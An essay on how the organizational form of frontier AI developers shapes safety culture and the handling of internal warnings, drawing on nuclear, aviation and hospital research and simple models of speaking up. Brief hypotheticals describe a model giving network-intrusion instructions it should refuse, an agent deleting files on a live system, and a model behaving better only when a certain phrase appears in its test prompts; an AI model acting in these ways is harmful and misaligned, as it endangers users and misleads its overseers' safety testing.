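# How the organizational form of frontier AI projects shapes their safety culture

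## What organizational form and safety culture mean in an AI project

The organizational form of an artificial intelligence (AI) project is how many people work on it, how many layers of management it has, who owns and funds it, what deadlines it works to, and who may know what. Its safety culture is the shared habits and priorities that determine how much weight safety gets in daily work. Since the 1980s, engineers and sociologists have argued about how organizational form affects safety culture, mostly in nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms. The same question now applies to frontier AI projects, the organizations or units of larger organizations that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models.

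These projects train a model on very large amounts of data, test what it can do and how it fails, and release it to customers or the public. They also use unreleased models internally, for example to write software. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that an AI system can pose risks while its developers are still training it, whereas an aircraft starts to endanger people when it flies. Some warnings therefore matter long before release.

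Suppose an engineer at such a company tests a new model five days before its release, and the model gives working instructions for breaking into a corporate network, which its training should have made it refuse to do. The engineer may mention this to a colleague, write to a manager, file a report with a safety team, or decide that the test was probably faulty and say nothing. If the engineer files a report, someone may rerun the test, delay the release, add a filter, or explain why the result is harmless. Someone may also lose the report, or tell the engineer to stop bringing problems so late. Much of this depends on the organization and has little to do with the engineer's character. It matters whether the company has a safety team, whether the engineer is allowed to know what that team is working on, whether the company has announced the release date, and whether it can miss that date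 without serious consequences.

### Safety culture after Chernobyl

The phrase "safety culture" spread after the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station on 26 April 1986. That August, Soviet experts described the accident at a meeting of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. An IAEA advisory group wrote up the meeting in the *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), which attributed the disaster to "a remarkable range of human errors" and broken rules, combined with features of the reactor. The group concluded that formal procedures were not enough and that plants also needed a "nuclear safety culture". It did not define the term beyond calling it a process of reinforcement to use alongside disciplinary measures.

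The group later claimed to have coined the term, though Bisbey et al.'s *Safety culture* (2019) found a 1978 use in the scholarly database Scopus. The group did supply the standard definition. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) describes it as "that assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which gives safety issues at nuclear plants "overriding priority" and the attention "warranted by their significance". It depends on managers to provide policies, resources and clear lines of responsibility, and on staff to question what they are about to do, work carefully and tell others what they find. By 2016, according to ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019), the agency had widened the definition to cover protection and safety in general.

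The 1991 report recommends that safety override project schedules if necessary, and that large organizations have an independent internal unit that monitors safety and reports to senior management. It also recommends having enough experienced staff for people to work without undue haste, and it advises managers not to punish mistakes in ways that lead staff to hide them. Research organizations, it adds, should get relevant findings to the people accountable for safety in good time. The IAEA group presented these as practices it wanted to promote, so they are advice from experienced people rather than findings about what works.

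A year later the group revised its six-year-old account of Chernobyl, the accident that had led it to the idea of safety culture. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) moved much of the blame from the operators to the reactor's design, whose faults the Soviet account had partly left out. One supposed violation, running the reactor below a certain power, had broken no rule in force at the time. The group still thought that the operators had acted badly, but it now found a deficient safety culture among designers and regulators too.

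### Whether anyone can measure or manage it

The IAEA group expected every organization to read its advice and reply, "But this is what we do already." It answered that attitudes are intangible but leave tangible signs, which inspectors can use to judge them. The agency still works on this assumption. World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture* describes a model that organizations can use to set goals and measure progress.

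Some evidence suggests that culture makes a measurable difference. The psychologist James Reason (1997) noted that in 1995 a passenger's risk of being in a fatal accident varied 42-fold between the world's airlines, from 1 in 260,000 to 1 in 11 million. He thought safety culture probably accounted for the largest part of the gap. This was a judgement, and richer airlines in richer countries also have newer aircraft and better airports, which could also explain part of the gap. Other researchers have found that workplaces where staff think well of the safety climate have fewer minor injuries.

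Surveys have done worse when checked against investigations of serious accidents. Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker surveyed a Dutch military helicopter squadron in 2013, a few weeks before one of its helicopters struck a light post with its rotor (*'Ladder'-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes*, 2022). For each of 28 items, staff picked which of five descriptions, ranging from the least to the most mature culture, best fitted their workplace. Thirty-one of the squadron's 76 people replied, and their answers rated it very mature in how it balanced safety against the mission and in how it handled rule-breaking. Investigators who had no part in the survey named both as causes of the accident. In *Assessing safety culture*, Stian Antonsen had earlier compared a 2003 survey on the Norwegian oil platform Snorre Alpha with two investigations of a grave incident there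 in 2004, and that survey had also made the safety culture look better than the investigations did.

The title of the helicopter study overstates the evidence. Both organizations were included in these comparisons because something had gone wrong, and nobody checked whether squadrons without accidents scored any lower. The two cases do establish that a good score offers little reassurance. The score also depends on who answers. According to *I Asked 30,000 People in the Nuclear Industry About Safety Culture*, managers almost always rate safety culture higher than the people doing the work do.

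Outsiders have mostly had to judge AI companies' safety culture by scoring their documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave 8 of 12 companies 10 percent or less for risk culture, a near-synonym of safety culture. Such scores give companies credit for what they write down. On one item, xAI, which makes the Grok models, received 50 percent for stating that it "seriously considers safety and security", which may be true but would be easy to write even if it were not.

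The disagreement over management rests on a more basic one about what culture is. In *Taming Prometheus*, the sociologist Susan Silbey (2009) distinguished three ideas of culture in talk about safety: an attitude that causes behaviour, something an organization can engineer, and something that emerges from people's dealings with one another and that nobody fully controls. Silbey rejected the first two. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply the objection to AI and warn companies against treating culture like an operating system they can install.

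In *The use and abuse of culture*, the Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins (2018) is more optimistic about management but more critical of the term "safety culture", which he would like to ban from English. If it means that safety is the overriding priority, he argues, most businesses have none, since they exist to produce something else. He prefers to define culture as "the way we do things around here", and holds that an organization's structure creates it. He gives the example of Shell, which was worried about deaths in a Korean shipyard building a vessel for it. The oil company wrote into the contract that the area's senior manager would lose the job at once if anyone died. A manager was removed after the first death, and behaviour in the yard changed immediately. This is an anecdote from a lecture, and such a rule also gives managers a reason to hide near misses. By contrast, some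 months before a major accident at its Texas City refinery, BP trained staff there to notice and report early signs of danger. They did, but BP had set aside no resources to deal with the reports, so nothing happened and the staff lost faith in the exercise.

Hopkins's focus on practices is the better starting point for AI projects. A company's values are hard to observe from outside, whereas its practices leave evidence, such as who received a test result, how long they had to read it and what they changed. Asking about practices also leads investigators to look for causes. Saying that a company had "a bad safety culture" mostly redescribes what people did before an accident and leaves open why they did it. Possible reasons include deadlines, staffing and rules on access.

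### Four features of organizational form

Team size is the simplest feature of organizational form. In a restaurant kitchen with four cooks, whoever notices that the fridge is warm tells the head cook. In a hospital kitchen with ninety staff, the same person tells a shift supervisor, who files a request with the maintenance department. The message has further to travel, but the restaurant has no maintenance department. Kroll and colleagues recall the familiar lesson from software engineering that adding programmers to a project often slows it down, because the work of coordination grows.

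A project's funding horizon is how long it can go before its funders expect results. The shorter the horizon, the more reason a project has to keep working when waiting would be safer. Similarly, a builder who has one month's wages in the bank and gets paid when the roof goes on has more reason to work in a high wind than one with a year's money.

Publicity pressure is pressure to meet dates or expectations that comes from announcements, media attention or public rivalry. In the Australian railway case that Hopkins describes, top managers were under this kind of pressure from politicians and the public. Trains had to arrive within three minutes of the timetable, the managers received punctuality figures twice a day, and supervisors questioned late drivers sharply. Investigators of a crash at Glenbrook in New South Wales counted this focus on punctuality among the causes, because the driver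 had been speeding to make up time.

Secrecy means rules that limit who may know about the work, inside the project as well as outside it. The strict form is compartmentalization, which restricts workers to the information needed for their own tasks. For example, a firm that plans a takeover in secret may tell only six people. If an accountant at the firm once worked for the target and knows that its pension figures are wrong, but is not one of the six, the accountant will not raise the problem because they do not know the firm needs the information, even though nobody has told them to keep quiet.

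In practice, these features occur together. A secret project tends to keep its team small, and a company short of money has a reason to make exciting announcements. When such a project ignores a warning, it takes some work to tell which feature, if any, was responsible.

### Raised, heeded, suppressed

A concern counts as raised only when someone tells a person who can act on it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls the conditions that make this easy a "safety conscious work environment". *An Empirical Analysis of Human Performance and Nuclear Safety Culture* describes it as one in which employers encourage staff to take concerns to management or the regulator without fear of harassment or retaliation. The commission treats this as only one component of safety culture, which is sensible because a company can encourage staff to raise concerns and still fail to act on them.

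A company heeds a concern when the people with the power to act weigh it on its merits, even if they then overrule it. If a colleague shows that the engineer's network-intrusion test ran on an outdated copy of the model, and that the current copy refuses, the company can release on schedule and still have heeded the warning. Its reasons for going ahead must answer the concern. Outsiders will find this harder to judge than whether the release went ahead, and a disappointed engineer may honestly report being ignored.

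Suppression happens when someone blocks a concern or punishes the person who raised it. It can look like a technical change. Kroll and colleagues describe how the risk department of Silicon Valley Bank, an American lender to technology firms, ran a stress test showing that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bond holdings. The department responded by changing core assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and collapsed in a run by depositors.

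Many concerns fall between these outcomes. BP did nothing with the Texas City reports, though in Hopkins's account nobody blocked them. A warning can also fade on its way up a company without any one person suppressing it. Campos and colleagues describe how managers at each level have an incentive to pass on good news, so the people at the top may learn only a small fraction of what they need to know about risk.

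Hindsight bias makes all of this harder to judge. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, so after an accident every ignored warning looks decisive. Suppose staff at a company raise 200 concerns in a year and one describes the next accident. Investigators will read that one closely but will seldom read the other 199, some of which may have sounded just as urgent and come to nothing. The IAEA's 1992 report lists earlier events at similar Soviet reactors as signals that the industry "essentially ignored", but says that one of them, from 1975, pointed to the danger only "in retrospect".

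A fair judgement therefore depends on what people knew, and what reasons they gave, before the outcome. Silicon Valley Bank still looks bad by that standard. If interest rates had stayed low, few people would tell the story, but it would be just as suspicious that the bank changed its assumptions after getting an unwelcome result.

### Why evidence from other industries is needed

There are too few frontier AI companies to settle these questions by studying them alone. Campos and colleagues name sixteen developers that had published a safety framework or had promised to publish one by February 2025, and these differ in ownership, size and funding all at once. The companies are also young. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so they lack the decades of records available for airlines and reactors. Because much of their work is secret, outsiders learn of internal concerns mainly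 when a company publishes them or an employee speaks out, and neither gives a representative sample.

Kroll and colleagues think AI projects can learn a great deal from older industries. In their reading of disasters from Chernobyl to the Boeing 737 MAX, people usually knew of the hazards beforehand but failed to act for social and economic reasons that do not depend on the technology. The argument is persuasive when those reasons are deadlines, hierarchy or the fear of bringing bad news.

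What counts as heeding a warning is less clear in an AI project than in aviation. US aviation rules require catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and an engineer can compare a worrying result with that limit. When Campos and colleagues wrote, no AI developer had set itself an explicit limit of this kind. An engineer at an AI developer brings the result to people who must first decide how much risk is too much, often as the release date approaches.

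## Theories of why warnings are raised, lost or overruled

After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however hard their staff try to prevent them. His argument, known as normal accident theory, rests on two properties, which *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* defines. Interactive complexity is the potential for parts of a system to affect each other in ways that nobody planned or expected. Tight coupling means that trouble in one part spreads quickly to others and leaves little time to step in. In a system with both, two small failures can combine into something that operators do not understand until it is too late.

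Perrow's *Normal Accidents* sorts industries and institutions by complexity and coupling. Nuclear plants are complex and tightly coupled, while dams are tightly coupled but simple. Universities and research firms are complex but loosely coupled, since people can usually wait to deal with a failed experiment. By that logic, much of an AI company's research is loosely coupled, but an AI model that runs code on the company's own systems overnight is not.

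No hierarchy can meet the demands of both properties. As *Book Review* explains, operators who face unpredictable interactions must be free to act at once on their own judgement, but tight coupling requires central control because each operator's actions change the situation for the others. In the political scientist Scott Sagan's reading of the theory, adding backups can even cause accidents, because they make a system harder to understand and tempt people to take risks.

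Normal accident theory covers fewer disasters than its reputation suggests. In *Normal Accidents Living with High Risk Technologies*, published in The Montreal Review, Perrow wrote that Chernobyl and Fukushima were not normal accidents, because in a normal accident everyone tries very hard to play safe. The theory therefore explains why there is sometimes no warning to give, and is less relevant to cases where managers ignored a warning.

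### The reply from the aircraft carriers

In 1984, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organizations that did hazardous work with few accidents. They were the political scientist Todd La Porte, the psychologist Karlene Roberts and the physicist Gene Rochlin. Their work started the field of high-reliability research, whose best-known cases are US aircraft carriers.

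*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) reports that the steep formal hierarchy on aircraft carriers mostly gave way to argument and negotiation during flight operations, where the researchers had expected formal orders. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had a duty to stop flights on seeing danger, without asking anyone first. Superiors might criticize the decision later, but they did not penalize a sailor for being wrong. Up to a dozen people listened in while crews set the gear that catches each landing aircraft. By April 1987, the USS *Enterprise* had completed 250,000 such landings, which took about a million settings, with no recorded setting error that led to the loss of an aircraft.

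Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld (1999), in *Organizing for High Reliability*, shifted attention from an organization's structure to what its people do from moment to moment, which they called collective mindfulness. In their account, staff at reliable organizations keep looking for small failures, distrust simple explanations, and let whoever knows most about a problem make the decisions, regardless of rank. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists redundancy and decentralized authority among the school's recommendations. The advice on redundancy directly contradicts normal accident theory.

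According to high-reliability theory, large organizations can operate safely, and so can organizations that keep secrets from outsiders. Aircraft carriers, one of the theory's examples, have thousands of people aboard and restrict their radio traffic to avoid detection, while the crew talk constantly among themselves.

The evidence is limited because the researchers chose organizations that already seemed to succeed, and *Organizing for Reliability* concedes that the units they studied did not necessarily represent the wider organizations. Another of their cases, air traffic control, keeps aircraft five miles apart, which loosens the coupling, so Perrow's supporters can reply that their theory does not apply to it. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticize both schools and argue for analysing the system as a whole, partly because a system can be unsafe even when its parts are reliable.

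Abnormal behavior is also harder to spot in AI projects, because the people who test a new model are still finding out what it normally does, whereas experienced aircraft carrier crews listen for departures from a routine they have heard thousands of times.

### Warnings that fade without anyone hiding them

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA decided to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) introduced the concept of structural secrecy, in which ordinary division of labour and hierarchy hide information without anyone intending it. Specialists know their own part of the work, and reports get shorter as they move up. At an AI company, a testing team's sixty-page report might become a paragraph in a release memo and then a green cell in a spreadsheet. Even if each summary were honest, an executive who read only the spreadsheet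 would not know what worried the testers.

Vaughan's other concept, the normalization of deviance, begins with a warning sign that people take seriously. They analyse it, find reasons to consider it tolerable and go ahead. If nothing bad happens, the decision becomes a precedent, and the same sign needs less explanation next time. A clean record can easily mislead them. If a flaw causes disaster in one use out of 25, about 66% of teams with that flaw (0.96^10) would still have a clean record after ten uses. In Vaughan's account, these people are conforming to their group's standards, so telling them to follow the rules does little good.

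The concept is hard to apply before an accident, because engineers do sometimes learn from experience that a sign is harmless, and at the time this looks much like getting used to a danger. It helps to check whether anyone ran a test that could have shown the sign to be dangerous, or whether the team only counted the times nothing went wrong.

Ron Westrum, another American sociologist, put more weight on leaders. Westrum's typology, first presented in 1988, sorts organizations by how information flows in them. In a pathological organization, leaders care most about their own power, and people hide bad news because bosses punish whoever brings it. In a bureaucratic one, leaders care about rules and departmental territory, so a warning has to go through the proper channel and may get stuck there. In a generative one, leaders care most about the mission and look for bad news. Westrum's view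 implies that a large company can handle warnings better than a team of six. However, the typology is close to circular, because if observers call a company pathological for punishing messengers, the label cannot also explain why it punishes them.

### Why staff leave or keep quiet

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organization they belong to gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Loyalty keeps people around long enough to complain. When leaving is easy, those who care most about quality tend to go first, and the organization loses its best critics. But managers also have more reason to listen to someone who could plausibly leave.

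An AI researcher with offers from rival companies can leave easily. Managers may therefore act on a concern to keep the researcher, or they may find after a year of departures that none of the remaining staff raise objections. The theory does not establish which effect is stronger. Secrecy makes departures less useful as a warning, because when former employees cannot say why they left, outsiders cannot tell whether they did so in protest or for a better salary.

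Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken explained in *Organizational Silence* (2000) why most people in an organization may neither leave nor complain. They traced this silence to managers who fear negative feedback and believe that staff are self-interested, management knows best and disagreement is unhealthy. Such managers centralize decisions and give staff few ways to send information upward. Staff conclude from this, and from one another's stories, that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. Morrison and Milliken expected such silence to be more common in organizations with many layers of management and scarce resources.

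### Team size

Even with good managers, people may stay silent because each expects someone else to speak. Social psychologists had observed this in experiments with bystanders to emergencies, and *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) later modeled it as a game. Suppose N engineers see the same alarming test result. Each gains b if at least one of them reports it, and whoever reports it loses c, which is smaller than b. An engineer who was the only witness would report it, since b − c is positive.

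With N witnesses, let q be the chance that each one stays silent. An engineer who reports gets b − c for certain. One who stays silent gets b unless the other N − 1 are silent too, for an average of b(1 − q^(N−1)). In equilibrium these two payoffs must be equal, since otherwise everyone would switch to the better option. This gives q^(N−1) = c/b, so q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)). The chance that all N stay silent is q^N, which equals (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

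If reporting costs a fifth of what it gains each person, so that c/b = 0.2, the results are:

| Engineers who saw the result | Chance that a given engineer reports it | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 20% |

Most of the rise in the chance that everyone stays silent occurs by the time there are ten witnesses, and that chance never exceeds c/b, the ratio of the cost of speaking to the benefit of having the warning raised. N counts only the people who saw the result, who may number two in a company of five thousand. The cost of speaking matters more than the size of the group. If c/b falls from 0.2 to 0.01, the chance that ten engineers all stay silent drops from 17% to 0.6%. An aircraft carrier lowers this cost when it does not penalize sailors for wrongly halting flights.

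Another remedy is to decide in advance who is responsible for raising the warning. Archetti (2009), in *The volunteer's dilemma and the optimal size of a social group*, applied the same equation to animals that give alarm calls, and noted that Florida scrub jays take turns as sentinels. A company that makes one named engineer responsible for reporting test failures in effect reduces the number of potential volunteers, N, to one.

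The calculation assumes that the engineers decide at the same moment without talking, that they all lose the same by acting and gain the same if someone acts, and that they care about nothing else. Diekmann found that the game has a definitive solution only when players can communicate freely. In *Multiple teams and the volunteer's dilemma*, Konrad (2025) analysed people who can coordinate within small teams but not between them, and found that the total payoff depends on the number of teams, provided that people lose nothing by coordinating. In *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma*, Battaglini and Palfrey (2024) let people's private losses from acting differ, and found that the chance that someone acts then need not fall steadily as the group grows.

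Real people also differ in what they want. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, put subjects in groups of two to eight and gave everyone but one member a $10 bonus. Any of the others could give up $1 or $4, depending on the version, to help that person, and only the first to volunteer paid. Between 15% and 36% volunteered at the first possible instant, which makes sense only for someone who wants to be the one who helps. If 15% of engineers were like this, the chance of having none among fifty witnesses would be 0.03%. But the 15% comes from the version where helping was anonymous and cost $4, and an engineer who accuses a manager of a mistake can lose far more.

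Each person may also lose less by speaking when others join in, since twenty people are harder to punish than one. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (Amir, Machowska and Tian, 2025) assumes that this loss falls exponentially with the number of speakers. If a lone speaker loses 0.2 of the benefit, two speakers lose 0.04 each and three lose 0.008 each. Complete silence is then less likely in a larger group, with a chance of about 0.2% for two people and 0.04% for a hundred.

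*An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) tested the original game in a laboratory. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the model predicts, but it also became rarer for nobody to volunteer. The model therefore explains well why an individual engineer in a large group keeps quiet, but it is a poor reason to believe that everyone in the group will.

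### Layers of management

After someone reports a problem, the warning still has to reach a person who can delay the release. Suppose it has to go through four levels of management, and each level passes on 80% of the warnings it receives. Then 41% of warnings reach that person (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). With two levels, 64% would. In the case of ten witnesses, where the chance that someone speaks is 83%, the chance that a warning is raised and gets through all four levels is about 34%.

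If staff know that only 41% of reports arrive, the expected gain from reporting falls to 41% of its earlier value, and c/b rises from 0.2 to 0.49. The chance that all ten engineers stay silent then rises from 17% to 45%, and the chance that the warning reaches the top falls to about 22%. This illustrates Morrison and Milliken's point about futility, since a hierarchy that loses warnings also discourages people from giving them.

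With a second, independent route that has the same losses, such as a safety team that reports separately, 65% of reports would arrive instead of 41%. High-reliability researchers favour this kind of redundancy. Sagan's objection applies here too, since managers on each route may rely on the other and take less care. The routes are also not independent if both end with the same executive.

Filtering concerns is part of a manager's job. Senior executives cannot read them all, so it helps when a manager stops the weakest fifth. In the calculation, however, managers lose warnings regardless of quality. The true pattern could be worse, because managers have an incentive to pass on good news.

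### Funding horizon and publicity

Managers can also receive a warning intact, accept every fact in it, and still overrule it. Suppose testers find a flaw just before launch. Fixing it takes a month, which costs the company $50 million, and launching without the fix carries a 5% chance of causing $2 billion of harm later. The expected harm is $100 million, so it is worth waiting. But if managers count only 40% of the later harm, they weigh $40 million against $50 million and launch.

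Managers might count only 40% of the harm for several reasons. The owners of a company worth $800 million cannot lose more than that, however much harm it does to other people. Managers may expect to have changed jobs by the time the harm appears, or funders may judge them on this year's results. Whatever the reason, it takes a stronger warning to make them wait. Managers who count all the harm will wait if the chance of disaster is above 2.5%. If they count only 40% of it, they will wait only if the chance is above 6.25%, so the testers' estimate of 5% is no longer enough.

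A company that must raise money soon also faces a higher cost of waiting. If the same $800 million company needs funding within weeks, and a delay adds a 10% chance that the fundraising fails and the company closes, the expected cost of waiting rises by $80 million to $130 million. The company then launches even if its managers count all the harm.

Rochlin and colleagues saw a milder version on a Navy aircraft carrier. The Navy had shortened the ship's training period by two weeks to save money, so the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise. The researchers judged the risks to people and equipment to be visibly higher. They also called the Navy a "can-do" organization that was reluctant to say it was not ready. They observed only one ship and made no measured comparison.

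An announced launch date has the same effect as a short horizon. Suppose the company has publicly announced a date, and missing it would cost a further $60 million in refunds, lost customers and a lower share price. Waiting then costs $110 million, more than the $100 million of expected harm, so the company goes ahead. The same warning would have stopped the launch if it had come before the announcement. Part of the $60 million is not a loss to society, because some of the lost customers buy from a rival.

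Publicity can have the opposite effect when a company has promised to release nothing that hasn't passed a particular test, because the company will face consequences for breaking that promise. Patient funding removes the fear of running out of money, but owners who can wait ten years may still ignore harm to strangers.

### Secrecy

Suppose one team at an AI company discovers that a model behaves better whenever a certain phrase appears in its instructions. Another team runs the safety tests before release, and all its tests happen to contain the phrase. The results therefore don't show how the model behaves without the phrase, but only someone who knows both facts would notice. If neither team may read the other's work, nobody can raise a warning.

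The problem grows quickly with the number of compartments. If a hazard depends on two facts, and each is equally likely to land in any of ten compartments, the chance that both land in the same one is 10%. With three facts, the chance is 1%. Abolishing the compartments would make it possible to connect the facts, but someone would still have to read both teams' reports, and Vaughan's structural secrecy is a reason to expect that often nobody will.

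There is a serious case for secrecy. People may speak more bluntly in a meeting if they do not expect their words to appear in a newspaper or in court. An engineer who fears a lawsuit might write "some open questions remain" instead of the "this is not safe" they would have put in a confidential memo. Secrecy might also slow a race between companies. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams that can go faster by skimping on safety. It finds that the danger rises the more the teams know about each other's capabilities, since a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to cut corners. But the model is very simple, and in practice a company that knows nothing about a rival may imagine that the rival is ahead.

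Both arguments support keeping information from outsiders. They support keeping one safety team from reading another's results only because a secret is easier to keep when fewer people know it. A project that wants protection from rivals and the press therefore has to decide how much ignorance among its own teams it will accept in exchange.

### What the theories predict

| Feature | Reasons to expect that more warnings go unraised or unheeded | Reasons to expect little harm, or a benefit | Do the theories disagree? |
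|---|---|---|---|
| Large team with many layers | Vaughan: more specialists and summaries hide more. Diekmann: each witness is less likely to speak. Morrison and Milliken: more layers breed silence. | Rochlin and colleagues: large crews stay reliable if anyone can stop work. Amir and colleagues: speaking is safer in numbers. | Yes, especially on whether extra people and backups help. |
| Short funding horizon | Cost calculation: managers discount later harm, and delay may threaten the company's survival. Morrison and Milliken: scarce resources breed silence. | Normal accident theory: in complex, tightly coupled systems, accidents happen even with ample funding. | Little on the direction, more on how much patient funding would help. |
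| Publicity pressure | Cost calculation: an announced date makes delay dearer. Vaughan: each launch that goes well makes the next warning easier to accept. | A public safety promise makes a careless launch dearer. | Partly. The effect depends on what the company promised. |
| Secrecy | Vaughan and Westrum: blocked information hides hazards. Hirschman: silent departures warn nobody. | Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman: rivals who know less about each other race less. Confidential debate may be franker. | Yes on secrecy towards outsiders, hardly at all on internal compartments. |

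## Experiments and statistics on speaking up, deadlines and money

Researchers can't randomly assign AI companies to be large, poor or secretive, so they have tested these theories on what they could vary or count. Psychologists have staged emergencies and asked volunteers to judge fictional projects. Economists and health researchers have used the records of hospitals, airlines and other employers. Most of this work concerns team size, deadlines or money, and addresses secrecy only indirectly.

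### Witnesses who cannot see each other

*Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) reports the best-known experiment on bystanders, run at New York University. Each student sat alone in a small room with headphones and a microphone, supposedly to discuss the problems of college life with other students over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. One recorded student said he was prone to seizures. When his turn came again, he began to stammer, choke and beg for help, and after about two minutes the intercom cut him off. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the real student could not find out what anyone else was doing. The researchers timed how long the student took to leave the room and find an assistant in the corridor, up to a limit of six minutes.

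| People who supposedly heard the fit | Students tested | Reported it before it ended | Average time (seconds) | Chance that at least one person in such a group would report it by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 52 | 85% |
| 2 | 26 | 62% | 93 | 86% |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 166 | 84% |

People usually quote the third column. The last column uses a formula from the same paper: if each of n people acts with probability p, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. By the end of the fit, five witnesses would have been about as likely as one to get the victim some help, but the help would have come later. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone students had acted, and none of those who thought four others were listening had. By the end of the six minutes, every lone student had reported the fit, compared with 62% of the students in the largest groups. At that rate, a group of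 five would still have a 99% chance of producing at least one report.

In an AI project, having many witnesses therefore matters most when someone must respond within minutes, for example when an AI agent is deleting files on a live system. If a test result arrives two weeks before a release, slow individual responses may do little harm as long as somebody eventually responds.

The groups were small, so the fall from 85% to 31% was a fall from 11 of 13 students to 4 of 13. The difference in speed between lone students and those with one other witness was not statistically significant. The students were also strangers with no careers at stake, and a choking man is easier to recognize as an emergency than an odd test score.

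Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané concluded that these students were still deciding whether to act. Students in the larger groups said that they had been aware of the other listeners but that this had not affected what they did, although they were less likely to help than students in smaller groups. A company that asks its staff why they kept quiet may therefore never learn that they were relying on one another.

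Darley and Latané also pointed out that their set-up differed from a fire, where people can watch each other's reactions. It was closer to an emergency whose witnesses are separated by walls. That makes it a fair model of a compartmentalized project, where staff on several teams know that others have received the same alarming result but are not allowed to ask what they are doing about it. The experiment cannot show how much the separation affected the results, since no group could talk.

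### Open secrets at work

Hussain, Shu and colleagues (2019), in *The voice bystander effect*, tested the same idea on problems at work. They surveyed 132 employees and their managers at a large electronics company, ran a laboratory experiment in which 163 undergraduates worked under a boss, and asked 440 working adults in America how they would act in an imagined situation (sample details from Maryland Smith's *The Science of Open Secrets at Work*, 2019). In all three studies, people were less willing to take a problem to management when they believed more of their colleagues knew about it.

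The result held after the researchers controlled for whether people thought it was safe to speak up and whether they expected it to do any good. Morrison and Milliken emphasized fear and futility as causes of silence, so some silence would remain in a company that had dealt with both. The researchers also argued that the effect is most likely where colleagues get on well with their managers. Each employee may assume that a teammate who talks to the boss every day has already mentioned the problem, so an approachable manager could be the last to hear about it.

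The survey result may instead arise because management has already heard of the problems everybody knows about and declined to fix them, which would make reporting them again a waste of time. The two experiments avoid this difficulty, but a student in a laboratory risks little, and what people say they would do in an imagined case is only a rough guide to what they do. The finding also concerns each person's willingness to speak, and the seizure experiment gives reason not to infer from it that the whole group stays silent.

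As in the volunteer's dilemma, the relevant group size is the number of people who know about the problem. If an engineer posts a worrying result in a chat channel with 400 members, each member has little reason to pursue it. Sending it to two named colleagues might work better.

The size of a work group seems to have a modest influence at most on whether people speak up. *Predicting voice behavior in work groups* (LePine and Van Dyne, 1998) followed 441 full-time employees in 95 groups and had colleagues rate, six months later, how much each person spoke up with constructive challenges. Group size, management style, self-esteem and satisfaction with the group together explained 10% of the differences in these ratings. Some of the remaining differences must be noise, because colleagues are imperfect judges and six months is a long time.

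Group size and management style mattered more for employees with low self-esteem than for confident ones, and more for people who were happy with their group than for those who were not. If the same is true of AI researchers, a company that listens mainly to its confident critics would learn little about how its size or management style affects everyone else. But the ratings covered all kinds of constructive suggestions, and an employee who proposes a better meeting schedule might still hesitate to question a launch.

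### Why better hospital teams reported more errors

*Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) revealed a problem with counting reports, the obvious way to measure speaking up. Edmondson expected hospital units with good leaders and good working relationships to make fewer drug errors. For six months, trained investigators looked for errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals by reading patients' charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. Meanwhile, she surveyed 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists about their units, and 159 replied.

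The number of detected errors ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days and was higher in hospital units with better leaders. The correlation between the error rate and how well the nurse manager coached the staff was 0.74, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. Either good managers cause more mistakes, which seems unlikely, or their staff are more willing to admit them.

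Edmondson had several reasons to prefer the second explanation. The manager's coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with errors known only from voluntary reports, but 0.31 with errors that the chart review also found, which was not statistically significant with so few units. Bad drug reactions that involved no human error were unrelated to leadership. Sicker patients did not explain the pattern either. Another researcher, who had seen neither the survey nor the error figures, spent time in each of the eight units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. That ranking closely matched the error rates, with one unit out of place. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager had made her feel "on trial".

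With eight units, the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could be chance. Edmondson also accepted that her data could not separate the errors people made from those anyone detected, so she did not claim that the open units were safer. She later developed the idea into psychological safety, a team's shared belief that speaking up will not lead to punishment or ridicule.

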